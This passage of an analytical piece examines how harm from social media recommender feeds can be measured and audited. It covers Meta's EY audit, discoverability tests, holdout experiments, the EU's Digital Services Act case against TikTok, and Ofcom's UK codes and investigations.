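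Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess the metrics in its enforcement reports and published the result in 2022. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the metrics according to the specified criteria and stated them fairly "in all material respects", meaning that EY found no errors large enough to matter to a reader.

But Meta set the criteria itself, and figures can meet them without being comparable over time. In 2025, reviewer training helped to double Meta's figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook, yet an auditor could have found that Meta calculated the figures correctly both before and after the increase.

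The obvious objection to both reviews is that Google and Meta paid for them. The companies also chose the reviewers and the questions, and neither asked how much harm its recommender adds. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts too, but the law decides what those auditors have to check.

A stronger review would also check the labels, which can require a large sample. Suppose an auditor examines 2,000 randomly chosen views that reviewers had labelled harmless and finds no violations. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such views contain a violation. If the company publishes a prevalence of 0.10%, the violations its reviewers missed could still outnumber those they found. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the auditor would have to check 30,000 views without finding a violation, or sample the riskier views more heavily, as the platforms do.

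### Discoverability tests

An outsider without access to a company's records can still test how easily someone who looks for harmful content finds it, which is known as its discoverability. Researchers at the University of Michigan have assessed discoverability metrics for validity, reliability and resistance to gaming. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports a test of search engines in which 33% of the links on Google's first page of results and 54% of those on Bing's led to pornography sites without age checks or similar protections.

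A metric is valid if it measures what people use it to judge. Ofcom's percentages are a reasonable guide to what a child who searches for pornography would find. They are relevant because, in an Ofcom monitoring study of children aged 8 to 14, 62% of those who visited pornography sites had come directly from a search engine at least once. But the percentages don't measure how many children search, and only 8% of the children in the study visited such a site.

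On social platforms too, harmful videos may be easy to find through search even if the feed never recommends them, so a discoverability test can't replace a measure of prevalence or amplification.

A metric is reliable if repeating the test gives a similar result. Ofcom tried to imitate users who were not logged in, but someone with an account and a search history might see different links. If 30% of 200 searches return harmful content, chance alone gives a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, and choosing different search terms could change the result by more than that.

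A company that knows a test's search terms can easily game it by blocking those terms and leaving the misspellings that users switch to. A tester can guard against this by keeping some terms secret. Suppose a tester publishes 100 terms and keeps another 100 secret, and 30 terms on each list lead to harmful content. A year later, 5 of the published terms and 28 of the secret ones still do. The company has cleaned up the published list but done little about other harmful terms. However, other researchers can't repeat a test if they don't know its terms.

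### Asking companies to run the experiment

Searches and automated accounts can't show how a recommender affects real people. A company can measure this by randomly assigning its users to different rankers. In 2021, experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative set up by governments, proposed that companies use these internal test methods to answer questions of public interest, such as whether recommenders draw users towards terrorist and violent extremist content.

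Under the proposal, the company would run the study on its own systems, and outside experts would help choose the question and see the overall results. Nobody outside the company would need individual users' records, which avoids a common objection to outside research. The study would also add little work for the company, because large platforms already run thousands of experiments a year.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a video app's ranker increases the amount of extreme dieting content that teenagers see. The company gives a random group of teenagers a less personalised feed, labels a sample of views from that group and from the other teenagers, and reports the difference with its margin of error. The regulator should set the definition of extreme dieting content and the smallest difference the test must be able to detect beforehand. Otherwise the company could run a small test,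 find no significant difference and call its ranker harmless.

The comparison feed should also be one that people expect to be safer than the current feed. Showing some teenagers extra dieting videos would answer the question too, but it would be hard to justify.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company can decline questions whose answers might embarrass it, and it can stop cooperating after a bad result.

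### The duties in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of these duties are especially useful for checking a company's claims about harm.

| Article | Duty of the platform | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including those that arise from the recommender's design | How the company thinks its ranker contributes to harm |
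| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Whether the safeguards work |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Whether an auditor agrees that the company meets its duties |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | What the feed actually showed people |

The risks in Article 34 include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, so a company can't limit its assessment to content that is illegal or breaks its own rules. But the company chooses how to estimate the risks, and many companies use ratings such as "medium" when a number would be more informative.

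Under Article 37, the platform pays the auditor, as Meta paid EY, but the law sets the scope. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The Act sets no maximum for views of harmful content, so two auditors could look at the same 10% reduction in exposure and disagree about whether the safeguard was effective.

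Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. This access could let researchers measure how much a recommender amplifies violations that are too rare to measure with their own samples. But the article doesn't let researchers order a new experiment, so the proposal from the Global Partnership on AI would still be useful.

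### The EU's case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

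The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender creates this risk, as Article 34 requires, and that its safeguards are not effective enough to satisfy Article 35. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told journalists that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. They want TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch.

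Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose to focus on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. A prevalence figure based on TikTok's rules would count none of these videos as harmful, however many a teenager watched in a row.

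TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). In February, it rejected an earlier set of findings, on addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called those findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and respond.

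Outsiders are less able to check the allegations, because the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Secret search terms involve the same trade-off. The secrecy matters less for the first allegation, because anyone can read TikTok's published risk assessment and judge whether it is adequate. It matters more for the second, because to judge whether the safeguards work, readers would need to know how the Commission tested them and how often they failed.

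### Removal data as evidence for a different safeguard

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment does not match its main safeguard. The safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos that comply with TikTok's rules but whose themes may become a problem when repeated. Yet TikTok supported its estimate of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removal figures do not measure whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

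Suppose TikTok removes 95% of the self-harm videos that break its rules, and 3% of teenagers have feeds in which more than a tenth of the videos are about sadness or weight loss. The dispersion models are valuable if switching them off would raise the 3% to 6%, and useless if the share would stay at 3%. The removal rate is 95% either way, so it doesn't measure whether the models work.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. TikTok grouped repeated exposure with extended use and users comparing themselves with others, and rated the risk of the category as a whole medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell how much of the reduction TikTok attributed to dispersion, or whether it thought the models worked as well for teenagers as for adults. Isola adds that the report doesn't disclose how much repetition the models tolerate, and that it measures user controls by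 how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

A holdout would provide the missing evidence. TikTok would need about 48,000 teenagers in each group to detect a fall from 3% to 2.7%, assuming it could classify everything they watched. It should do this with a different classifier from the one in the dispersion models.

TikTok may already have had similar evidence from the US, where it withheld the safety change from about 10% of users. Martin describes the change as an attempt to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. By comparing those users with everyone else, TikTok could have estimated how much the change reduced such exposure. This estimate wouldn't prove that its current models work in the EU, but it would be much more relevant than a count of removals.

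If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision by early December 2026. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the current preliminary finding as the fifth in the case. Its *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) criticises the lack of far-reaching consequences for TikTok so far and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

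The case may affect other platforms sooner than it affects TikTok. Officials told journalists that they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok", and that the investigation had directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. That law would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a ranker that gave 99% of its weight to watch time and 1% to survey answers might comply without showing children anything different.

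### Safety metrics in UK recommender tests

The UK's approach comes closer to addressing the launch tests that companies use to choose a ranker. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom writes codes of practice that companies can follow to meet their legal duties. One measure in its illegal content code concerns tests of recommenders on a platform's own users.

Ofcom's December 2024 codes include a measure for services that test changes to their recommender systems and have a medium or high risk of at least two of the illegal harms that Ofcom lists. When such a service tests a change, it should collect safety metrics that help it judge whether the change would expose users to more illegal content. It should record the results and use them to decide on the design. Ofcom has since strengthened its codes, most recently in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*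 (2026), so a company should check the current text before relying on this summary.

A company that follows this measure records some of what an auditor would want in a launch log. But the measure sets no limit on harm, so a company could record that a new ranker increases exposure to illegal content, consider the result and launch it anyway. The record would at least show that the managers knew about the increase, if the metric was precise enough to detect it.

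The measure also depends on how companies rate their own risks, because it doesn't cover services that rate them as low. Ofcom has found that these ratings can be unreliable. It explains in *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) that it requested more than a hundred risk assessments after its rules to protect children took effect, and found unacceptable problems in many of them. Many companies changed their risk levels after Ofcom gave them feedback. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, significantly changed its ratings in several key areas.

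The measure concerns illegal content, so it would not cover most of the videos in the EU's case against TikTok. Ofcom's separate codes for protecting children do cover some legal content. They recommend that services keep the most harmful kinds, such as content that promotes suicide or eating disorders, out of children's feeds and make other harmful kinds less prominent. Companies may use other measures if these also meet their legal duties.

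Another of Ofcom's demands could make harm to children harder to measure. In March 2026 it told companies to stop testing new products on children and to assess the risks of significant changes before launching them. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and Roblox agreed to notify Ofcom when they complete such an assessment, while TikTok said it would do so "where required". If companies also stopped including children in tests of new rankers, they would have to predict the effect on teenagers from the effect on adults. Meta's own research suggests those predictions could be wrong, because engagement terms had an especially strong influence on what teenagers saw. A reasonable compromise would be to test a ranker on adults first, then on teenagers only if the company expects it to be at least as safe as the current one.

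### Ofcom's dispute with TikTok and YouTube

In the same letters, Ofcom demanded that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube stop pushing harmful content to children in their feeds. It published the companies' answers on 21 May 2026. Meta promised to bring Instagram's stricter content settings for teenagers to Facebook, though Ofcom thought it too early to tell whether this would reduce harm. TikTok and YouTube made no new commitments on feeds.

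Both companies said their feeds were already safe for children. YouTube wrote that it was "not only meeting the expectations set out, but, in many areas, exceeding them", and pointed to existing safeguards that reduce repeated recommendations of some content. TikTok's full reply is confidential, but it published a blog post about its safety work. The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok* reports that TikTok disputed Ofcom's characterisation.

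Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the argument. Ofcom relies largely on its survey, in which the share of children who recalled seeing harmful content hardly changed after the new duties took effect. The survey supports Ofcom's view that many children come across such content in their feeds, but it can't show what the same children would have seen with a different ranker. YouTube's letter and Ofcom's summary of TikTok's reply describe safeguards without showing how much they reduce exposure. Exposure also depends on how much harmful content reaches a platform, so even a company with excellent safeguards could expose many children to harm, and low exposure wouldn't prove that a company's safeguards work.

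To get better evidence, Ofcom has sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information about recommenders, and is considering whether to use two newer inspection powers.

| Power | Who does the checking | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The company answers Ofcom's questions | The company's own tests and its account of how the feed works |
| Skilled person's report | An independent expert audits the company | A check of whether the tests and labels support the company's claims |
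| Remote viewing | Ofcom watches the systems in operation | A check of whether they work as the company describes |

Ofcom argued that independent scrutiny may be the only way to understand these systems fully, but acknowledged that such inspections take a lot of resources. A skilled person's report seems the most useful for judging whether a feed is safe. Watching a ranker in real time would show what it recommends, but an expert with access to past experiments could estimate what would change if the company altered the ranker, and could also relabel a sample of views.

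Ofcom (2026) promised an update on feeds and inspection powers in July. On 16 July it opened a formal investigation into TikTok but did not announce one into YouTube. *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (Ofcom, 2026) covers TikTok's duties to protect children from harmful content and to use highly effective age checks. Ofcom said it would begin by using its formal powers to gather evidence, but did not mention an independent audit or remote viewing. It can fine TikTok up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. TikTok was "confident" that it met its obligations, according to *UK Opens Probe Into TikTok’s Child Safety Measures* (Channels Television, 2026).

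Age checks also affect harm metrics. TikTok infers users' ages from their behaviour, and Ofcom suspects that this method fails to identify many children. Suppose prevalence is 0.05% for the teenagers a platform recognises and 0.20% for those it mistakes for adults. If it misses a third of its teenagers and all teenagers view the same amount, true prevalence among them is 0.10%, twice the figure the platform would report. An auditor who checked only the calculation would not notice the error, because the missing teenagers would be in the adult data.

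Ofcom had planned to report on the investigation in October, but it appears to have published no outcome by early December. It lists a 6 November update on its wider campaign, about Snapchat's new protections against grooming. Ofcom also faces pressure to show results of its own. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, tells MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the regulator has to share metrics on what is actually happening to children.

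Those metrics will soon be harder to interpret because the UK plans to ban under-16s from social media, possibly from 2027. If the ban works, fewer children will see harmful content on these platforms even if no company changes its ranker. To tell whether feeds have become safer, Ofcom would have to report separate exposure figures for all children and for the teenagers who still use each service.
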